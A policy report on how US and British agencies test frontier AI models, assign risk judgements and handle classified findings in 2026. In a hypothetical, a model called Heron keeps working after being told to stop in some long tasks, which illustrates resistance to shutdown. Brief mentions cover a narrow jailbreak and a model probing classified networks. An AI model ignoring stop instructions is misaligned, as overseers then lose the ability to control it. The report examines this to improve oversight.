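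There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the break fits what was already public: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If so, the sudden fall was partly delayed progress and may not continue at the same rate. Analysts could test this explanation with training logs, but not with the 13 published numbers alone.

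Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but warns that loss alone has drawbacks as a basis for limits. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different text, so the curves don't show which is ahead. An outside tester with access to both companies' models could find out by running them on the same sample.

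METR has already used private information in a report on Anthropic, and readers disagreed about how much that information added. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. But in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was visible in Epoch AI's public scores. Both can be right, because public scores can show that a company's models are improving faster without showing how much of the research AI is doing. Readers also had to take much of the report on trust because, as dprkay (2026) noted in *dprkay's Shortform*, METR was allowed to share almost none of the data behind its main graph.

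### Do analysts with access to secrets forecast better?

The best evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast well comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability. One forecast, for example, gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division then checked the forecasts against what had happened.

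The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. The researchers also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Someone who gave the overall rate at which the events happened as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

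Their main fault was too little confidence, especially on harder and more important questions. The researchers could correct most of this afterwards by moving forecasts away from 50 per cent, for instance from 75 to 90 per cent. They had excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, but including these raised the score only to 0.090.

In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) reached similar results. They took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them. They found no evidence that analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

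Neither study shows that secret information made the analysts accurate, because nobody gave the same questions to people without clearances. The best-known comparison of that kind comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited members of the public, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reports that teams did about 10 per cent better than people working alone, and that training in probability also helped.

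People often say that the project's best forecasters beat US analysts with classified access by 30 per cent. David Ignatius popularised the figure in a 2013 Washington Post column, attributing it to a participant in the project. It means that the forecasters' error was 30 per cent lower, not that they were right 30 per cent more often. If the analysts' Brier score had been 0.20, for example, the forecasters' would have been 0.14.

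The comparison also took the analysts' forecasts from an internal prediction market, where cleared staff bet on future events, rather than from finished intelligence reports. A later comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that Good Judgment's best statistical method for combining forecasts beat this market, but the project's own prediction market did about as well as the classified one. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from how the project combined its forecasts.

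Researchers also disagree about whether the classified market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner concluded in 2018 that it was. Because the reports rarely stated numerical probabilities, Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate the probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on their study, objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, so they may not show what the reports meant. The readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. This improvement is only weak evidence that the reports helped, since the readers also had more time to think.

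These results suggest that well-organised outsiders can match cleared analysts on many geopolitical questions. Secrets may still be valuable, because an average over hundreds of questions can hide a few on which one intercepted message would have changed the answer.

Some AI questions are similar enough to the ones in these studies for the results to apply. For example, whether China will restrict the release of model weights within six months concerns a government's decision, and anyone could check the outcome. Long-range questions about technology are different. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Outsiders might also be unable to check the answers for unreleased models.

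Experience may matter too. Senior Canadian analysts, many of whom had spent years on their region, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Agencies have few people with comparable experience of frontier AI. But agencies could still attach a numerical probability to every forecast and check it later, as was done with the forecasts in the Canadian study.

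### Should a separate body do open-source work on technology?

If so much evidence about AI is public, a government might get better analysis from people outside its intelligence agencies. In 2020, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, proposed a US body of this kind called the National Science and Technology Analysis Center. It would study foreign science and technology mainly from open sources such as papers, patents and company records.

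The strongest argument for a separate centre is that it could hire people the agencies can't. Chinese-speaking engineers and chip specialists could start work without waiting for clearances, and foreign citizens might be eligible. The centre could also send its findings to companies and allies, and publish its methods for other experts to correct. Someone would have to follow slow changes, such as the growth of China's electricity grid, that rarely make news but affect how many chips the country can run.

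JPMorganChase has shown that an organisation can assess much of this without secret sources. Its study uses only open material to compare the United States and China on seven subjects, including chips, energy and finance. But relying on published results is risky. The study concludes that the gap between the two countries' models is narrower than benchmarks suggest, whereas CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 found a wider gap than the developer's own benchmarks had. An open-source centre would therefore need staff to test models as well as to review published material.

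Defenders of the existing agencies can reply that the agencies already do open-source work, and that the problem is how they treat it. Analysts and policymakers tend to value a secret report above a public document, even when the document is better evidence. Unclassified findings can also end up in classified reports, and someone then has to extract and review them before other people can read them. A new centre might take money and skilled staff from the agencies without changing either habit.

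The House Intelligence Committee preferred to strengthen the agencies' own work. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 encourages shared services for collecting, processing and distributing open-source intelligence, and calls for continued evaluation of AI tools for the task. These measures could speed up the work, but they wouldn't let the agencies hire people who can't get a clearance.

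The case for a separate centre is therefore good on hiring and publication, but weaker on getting policymakers to pay attention. Policymakers could have read about DeepSeek's importance in open sources months before it surprised many of them, so more public analysis might also have gone unread. The centre would need regular readers in the White House and the agencies, and a way for cleared analysts to send it questions without revealing secrets. Congress could first try a cheaper experiment by giving the same AI questions to an open-source team and to cleared analysts for two years, then publishing both sets of scores wherever secrecy allowed.

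## Who should test models, and who should judge the danger?

Testing a model is a separate job from judging how dangerous it is. Suppose testers find that a model raises a small group's chance of making a working chemical weapon from 2 to 6 per cent. If ten groups are trying independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 18 to 46 per cent. Testers can measure how much the model helps, but intelligence analysts are better placed to estimate how many groups are trying.

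Several US agencies share the testing of AI models. Since June 2026, the NSA has had the deciding role in assessing the models' cyber abilities. No public order makes any agency responsible for combining the results on every kind of risk into one judgement.

### What each agency can do

CAISI has signed testing agreements with five AI developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated their agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Its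 staff can therefore compare the unreleased models of competing companies, which no single company can do.

The NSA's AI Security Center can draw on secret knowledge of how governments break into networks. Its testers could, for instance, ask a model to attack a copy of a military system or find a flaw that nobody has made public. Because the center's test questions are secret, developers can't train a model on them, though the same is true of the questions CAISI keeps private.

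The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons. If a model explains how to build part of a bomb, most testers can't tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake, and the people who can must by law keep the correct answer secret. In NSM-25, the White House therefore excluded nuclear risk from the civilian institute's tests and assigned it to the Energy Department. The laboratories were to test models both as supplied and after modifications that might make them more dangerous.

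The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses test results more than it produces them. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a weakness, and it works with the hospitals, banks and utilities that a capable model might help someone attack. But in April 2026 CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability, although the NSA and CAISI did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

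In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a joint task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to bring these kinds of knowledge together. The AI Safety Institute chaired it, and its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten Energy Department laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST later announced a multi-agency task force that *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes as new, though it may be the same group.

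### Which of the 2024 roles survive?

NSM-25 required any agency that tested a model for safety to send its results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was therefore supposed to see all the results before its yearly report to the President. No later public order has replaced this requirement.

After NSPM-11 ended those orders, the agencies kept their staff and expertise, and CAISI continued testing, but their duties now come from other documents or from habit.

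| Body | Role under NSM-25 | Position since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Main contact for developers; unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risk and for autonomy | Voluntary agreements with five companies; the AI Action Plan still puts it in charge of evaluations |
| NSA | Classified tests of how far models could speed up cyber attacks | Stronger: its director decides which models count as "covered" |
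| Energy Department | Classified nuclear and radiological tests, with a yearly assessment for the President; a trial of classified chemical and biological tests | Executive Order 14409 does not mention it; the Action Plan calls for help from agencies with weapons expertise |
| CISA | Applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure | Helps to design the cyber benchmark and to get defensive tools to hospitals, banks and utilities |

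CAISI has lost the most standing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of the three new agreements, saying it would conflict with a planned executive order. Hadas Gold of CNN reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

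In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published findings in July on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible.

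By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Before the order, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump largely settled the matter for cyber ability on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House order works as follows:

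1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must consult several White House officials and NIST.
2. The process includes a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official for cyber policy), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Pentagon.
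3. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The access comes with terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

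The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. The NSA's director can therefore label a model but can't use section 3 to stop its release.

The arrangement provides limited evidence about risk in general because the benchmark covers only cyber ability and the 30-day period ends with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The NSA's director doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department, although its CAISI has the agreements with developers. The order doesn't mention the Director of National Intelligence either, so it doesn't connect the test result to the office that writes joint assessments, even though an intelligence agency is in charge of the test.

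Critics dispute the word "voluntary". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can refuse access but still be given the label, which the NSA applies using a benchmark the company can't see or contest. He is right about the text, but the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so in practice it can impose the label mainly on models already on sale.

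The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a better objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the same agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time when the window is only 30 days, but it would provide a second opinion without making the benchmark public.

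### How has the framework worked since August 2026?

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and people familiar with the plans expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Officials described it to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

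Secrecy made it harder to recruit participants. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that companies officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the terms. Critics also worry that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

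The White House also left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It told developers this on the same day that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion has a practical reason, since early access gives trusted partners little advantage if everyone can soon download the model. But a developer can't withdraw published weights after someone finds a danger, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones.

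It is hard to tell how much testing has taken place. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that he didn't name any participating company or establish that the programme was fully operating. Access could also mean using the models for the agency's own work, which may reveal little about their dangers.

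The clearest sign of routine testing came in September. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the 22nd. The National Cyber Director's office had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If the official was right, government testing had become normal for the largest companies within two months.

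Companies may feel pressure to take part. About two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. In July the companies began to need government approval for their lists of early users, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that a voluntary framework tends to become an expected standard when participation is wide.

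### One model and four risks

Suppose an American company plans to give a model called Heron to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to sell it publicly in April. The company asks whether Heron qualifies under the framework. The NSA runs its benchmark and finds that Heron can break into well-defended systems, and the director designates it a covered frontier model. Government testers can then have access from 30 January. CISA and the NSA also help the company choose which banks and utilities should get Heron early so they can repair their software.

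Meanwhile, the company sends Heron to CAISI under their separate agreement. CAISI's testers find that Heron gives some help with biological weapons and that, in 4 of 2,000 long tasks, it kept working after being told to stop. The Department of Energy's laboratories could test Heron's nuclear knowledge if the company gave them a copy, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to arrange that.

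| Risk from Heron | Who can measure it | Who decides what the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | NSA with secret tests, CAISI with unclassified ones | NSA's director, for the "covered" label |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, with Energy and Homeland Security for classified knowledge | Nobody named in the order |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy's laboratories | Energy is the natural choice, but the order doesn't name it |
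| Loss of control | The company and CAISI | Nobody named in the order |

No agency is clearly responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI model. CAISI can report that Heron ignored an instruction to stop in 0.2 per cent of tasks, but no public order assigns anyone to decide whether that rate is too high, or to act if it is. NSPM-11's test methods don't solve this problem, because they cover only AI that the government uses for national security.

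Biological risk is in a slightly better position because several agencies have the relevant knowledge, but whether a model is covered depends on a cyber threshold. If Heron were poor at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens, it would never become a covered model, and the 30-day arrangement would not apply to it, however alarming CAISI's biological results were.

Nobody has a standing duty to put the four results together. The National Cyber Director's office appears to coordinate much of the work, but its responsibility is cyber security. On 15 October 2026, a White House task force commissioned a broader report from the President's science advisers, covering cyber security, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Ashley Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The advisers could at least point out that no office has responsibility for loss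 of control. But the task force has only 120 days, and Heron's successor will need an assessment too.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that standards for internal controls are due in January. These auditors could check whether the company has a reliable way to stop Heron, but they would not know whether a foreign intelligence service was planning to steal it.

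Even a good test can have little effect if nobody has to use its results. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government restricted it in June, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations mattered little.

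### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain gives the leading role to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the department for science and technology. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has about 30 people and $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding, which works out to around 100 people and nearly $90 million.

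The institute works closely with the security agencies but is not one of them. It is a partner of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. British counterparts of the NSA said they could use Anthropic's Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A company can therefore deal with one civilian organisation while cleared specialists still have access to the model.

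Some evidence suggests that this produces useful tests. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAISI, because the White House had told it to stay quiet and companies may have left out findings it gave them privately. But the British institute has six times as much money as CAISI, so it should find more.

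The institute cannot compel a company to cooperate, and most of the models it wants to test are American. The White House's request in September 2026 showed how quickly the institute could lose early access. British testers could still study the models after release, but customers would already be using them by the time the testers found any danger. American officials had a reasonable case for testing American models first, but testing in both countries at the same time would have given the companies more warning of problems at little extra cost, provided the governments trusted each other's security.

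### Intelligence lead, civilian lead or a shared centre?

The NSA could lead all government testing, CAISI could lead it under a law that defines its duties, or Congress could create a shared centre where staff from CAISI, the NSA, the Department of Energy and CISA work under one head. A shared centre would need an unclassified office that deals with companies and a secure section for tests that use secrets.

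If an intelligence agency led the testing, it would be strongest on cyber attack and on protecting what testers learn. It would be weaker on other risks, because the NSA has no special knowledge of pathogens and loss of control is far from its usual work. Hadas Gold reports that some officials think CAISI is the only agency with the right staff for testing, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI's testers know frontier models well, but they can't judge a model's answers on nuclear topics without the Department of Energy's help. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler points out that some tests also need government secrets. For example, only the government can properly check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

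Access depends largely on whether companies trust the tester. The NSA is a customer as well as a tester, and it breaks into foreign networks. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, it has been using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A company might fear that the agency would keep quiet about a flaw to exploit it, or would want the model more because of a hacking ability the company wanted to restrict. Foreign companies have more reason to worry because, as Ropes & Gray notes, submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could cause legal and security problems in a developer's home country.

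Companies would probably be more open with CAISI, and much of the industry regards it as the natural contact. But trust also depends on whether the tester can keep its promises. CAISI can't assure a company that results will stay out of a political dispute if the White House can remove its head after four days and tell it what to publish. A law would reduce such pressure but not fully prevent it.

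A civilian lead would clearly be more open. CAISI can publish its methods and scores and let outside researchers find mistakes, whereas the NSA would normally have to keep both secret. A shared centre could publish the unclassified tests and withhold the rest, but officials might find it easier to classify everything than to separate the two, especially if the centre's head came from an intelligence agency.

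The shared centre is the best of the three designs on expertise, and it could match CAISI on trust if a civilian led it and companies' test results could not affect their government contracts. It would also make one body responsible for loss of control, if the law named that risk and required regular reports on it. Intelligence analysts could use the centre's results to judge who might exploit a model, without running the tests themselves. The main drawbacks are delay and bureaucratic conflict. Four agencies would have to give up staff and authority, and companies would keep releasing models during the reorganisation.

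A quicker option is to establish CAISI in law and restore the rule that other agencies send it their results. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's present work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The case for Energy is the strongest, because it already has secure laboratories, supercomputers and weapons experts. A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than Britain already spends.

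## What does classification do to public debate?

Government testers have good reasons to keep some findings about AI secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network would help other people do the same, and a report on an unreleased Chinese model could expose the informant who described it. Companies may also show officials results that they would never publish because competitors would read them.

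Secrecy harms public debate. Outside experts can't repeat the work and look for mistakes, and officials can choose to release only the findings that suit them. For example, after officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, the results it still published in July were about Chinese models. The few specialists who have seen the evidence can't discuss it, so public discussion is left to the many more who haven't. Members of Congress who want a law because of a classified briefing can't tell voters why they want it.

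Declassifying more would not remove all the secrecy that limits public debate, because companies keep secrets too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

### What did the Mythos test find?

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

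Warner spoke in open session, at a hearing on AI and the economy. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations. None worked for the NSA or Anthropic, so none was in a good position to confirm or correct what he said.

After The Economist quoted Senator Warner, social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that the agency had reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, warned against taking Warner literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats.

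Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*. The official said that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference between these accounts matters. Suppose the test covered 20 systems. In one version, the model starts outside the networks and breaks into 18 without help. In another, experts let it read the systems' software, and it lists serious flaws in 18. A senator repeating a conversation might describe either result as breaking into almost all of them. The first result would suggest that anyone with the model could attack the government's most sensitive networks, while the second might mainly show that the model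 was a good tool for repairing them.

In a letter opposing the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 cyber security experts and executives gave the public some reason for scepticism. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were judging from their own work, so they couldn't refute a claim about a secret test. But if they were right, another model might have done as well on the same networks, and the result would be as much evidence of the networks' weakness as of Mythos's ability.

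The public could check what Warner had said, but not how many systems the test covered, what access the model started with or how much people helped it. If those details were classified, Warner couldn't lawfully have disclosed them. The NSA could have cleared up much of the confusion by publishing a few numbers without naming any system.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office made a more careful statement about a secret. They said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Governments, Tech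 Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies backed a faster change.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published cryptographic results of its own, which readers could easily confuse with the unpublished discoveries. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, put the two together in the headline. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it was unclear whether the officials were referring to Anthropic's research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since said that the unpublished discoveries are separate.

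| | Anthropic's published results | Discoveries behind the official warning |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Lattice cryptography, the basis of the main replacement systems | Some systems in current use, which officials have not named |
| Who can examine the work | Anyone | The companies, the agencies and anyone they have told |
| Stated danger | No practical consequences for today's security | No immediate and widespread threat |
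| What officials advise | No change to the new lattice-based standards | Move to the new standards faster |

Anthropic wrote that its results lowered long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics behind the replacement encryption systems. A company that thought the secret discoveries were about the same mathematics might delay replacing its encryption, which is the opposite of what officials want.

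The public could properly debate Anthropic's results. Before publishing them, the company showed them to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which found that the main attack did not break the new US standards. Matishak and Martin report that other experts objected to the alarm, noting that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, was unaffected.

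Outsiders could not have that argument about the secret discoveries. Suppose breaking a system once required trying 2¹²⁸ keys. If a discovery cut this to 2¹⁰⁰, an attacker who could try a billion billion keys a second would still need about 40,000 years. If it cut the number to 2⁸⁰, the same attacker would need two weeks. Both discoveries would affect the system's security, yet officials could truthfully say that either one posed no immediate and widespread threat, since few attackers could devote two weeks of such computing to one key.

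In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But the agency had never approved those methods for such networks, and it doesn't say that anyone has weakened them. A bank reading the guidance can't tell whether to finish replacing them by 2030, the government's existing deadline for much of its own most important encryption, or to pay much more to finish next year.

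Officials had a good reason to issue a warning before they could explain it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) emphasises the NSA's claim that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Every month of delay therefore gives them more data, even if no attack works yet. Naming the weakened systems could also show hostile researchers, who have capable AI models of their own, where to look.

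The advice is also fairly safe to follow on trust, because the government was already planning the change and outside experts support it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly concludes that organisations should be able to replace any algorithm quickly instead of trusting one. The eight companies' support is evidence about the discoveries only if the companies had seen them, since they could have backed a faster change without seeing them.

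The NSA's history gives reasons both to trust and to doubt it. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA refused to explain part of the design of a US encryption standard, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics found that the design made the standard stronger. But in 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a back door in another standard, and the US standards agency later withdrew that standard.

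### How can anyone dispute a secret decision?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, the department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was.

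In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its refusals. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. That was a reasonable defence, but Anthropic had to guess what it was responding to. The two sides negotiated in private, and the department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. Outsiders never learned whether the government had stronger evidence or had overreacted.

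A developer that disputed the NSA's "covered frontier model" label could be in a similar position. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the developer's own engineers might not learn the results if they lack clearances. She also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role, though Congress can still use its ordinary power to ask questions. Hickok acknowledges the case for keeping the benchmark secret, since adversaries could use a public one to work out which attacks the government can detect.

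The classified annex to NSPM-11 raises a different problem, because it may contain instructions as well as evidence. The public memorandum says only that the annex, due by 3 September 2026, will "address sensitive national security issues". If the annex explains how to apply the policies that agencies must enforce by ending contracts, a company could lose a contract under a rule it wasn't allowed to read. No public evidence shows that the annex does this, but companies can't rule it out.

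Neither document creates rights that anyone can enforce in court. This is standard wording in presidential orders, and a company could still sue under other laws. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. But Ralls had lost property, and a court might not require the same protection when a label leaves a company free to sell its model.

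Citizens have even less information. Nolan reports that the public and much of the industry don't know which "trusted partners" get early access to the most capable models. A hospital left off the list can't find out what standard it failed to meet. It could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold those that are properly classified, and judges seldom overrule them.

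### What publishing the Iran estimate changed

The best-known case of publishing a secret intelligence judgement is the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. That October, Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told the agencies that they should not normally publish key judgements. His office made an exception on 3 December and published the key judgements on Iran. In 2005 the agencies had judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Officials thought the public should know that this assessment had changed, and they also expected the new finding to leak.

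Publishing the estimate had a large effect on policy. News reports led with the judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Critics of military action could cite the government's own analysts, and President Bush later wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands. Publication also made it harder for American diplomats to persuade other countries to tighten sanctions.

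Many readers missed a footnote explaining that the agencies used "nuclear weapons program" to mean weapon design and secret work on uranium. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb. The analysts had written the text for senior officials who already knew this. Two months later, McConnell told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would have described the programme differently.

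Officials therefore had two reasons to be wary of publishing again. The public could misread a technically accurate sentence, and a judgement written to inform the President could limit the President's options. The risk of misreading is a good reason to write a separate public text, with definitions in the opening sentence. An AI estimate would need to define just as carefully a phrase like "outside human control", whose vagueness made the 2026 survey of officials hard to interpret.

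The second reason is a much weaker argument for secrecy, because the main benefit of publication is that voters learn what the agencies believe, even if a President finds that inconvenient.

### Would other remedies work?

Officials could publish an open report and put sensitive details in a secret annex. Warner and four other senators asked the administration for a reply in this form in an August 2026 letter about its "black-box" process for restricting models. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* sensibly proposes that the NSA keep the technical details of its benchmark secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger the label, the standard of evidence and how the director decides. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether the label would apply.

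This would help developers more than it would help the public judge a particular finding. Officials would still decide what went into the annex and could put the most awkward evidence there.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could read the secret cryptographic discoveries and state publicly whether officials had described the danger fairly. The scientists in MEDEA showed that outsiders could work with secret data for years, and the panel that examined Anthropic's results showed that a company could get expert criticism before publication. The reviewers couldn't explain their reasons, so the public would have to trust them instead of checking the evidence. That trust would be easier to justify if a body such as the National Academy of Sciences chose the reviewers, because an agency that picks its own can avoid its critics.

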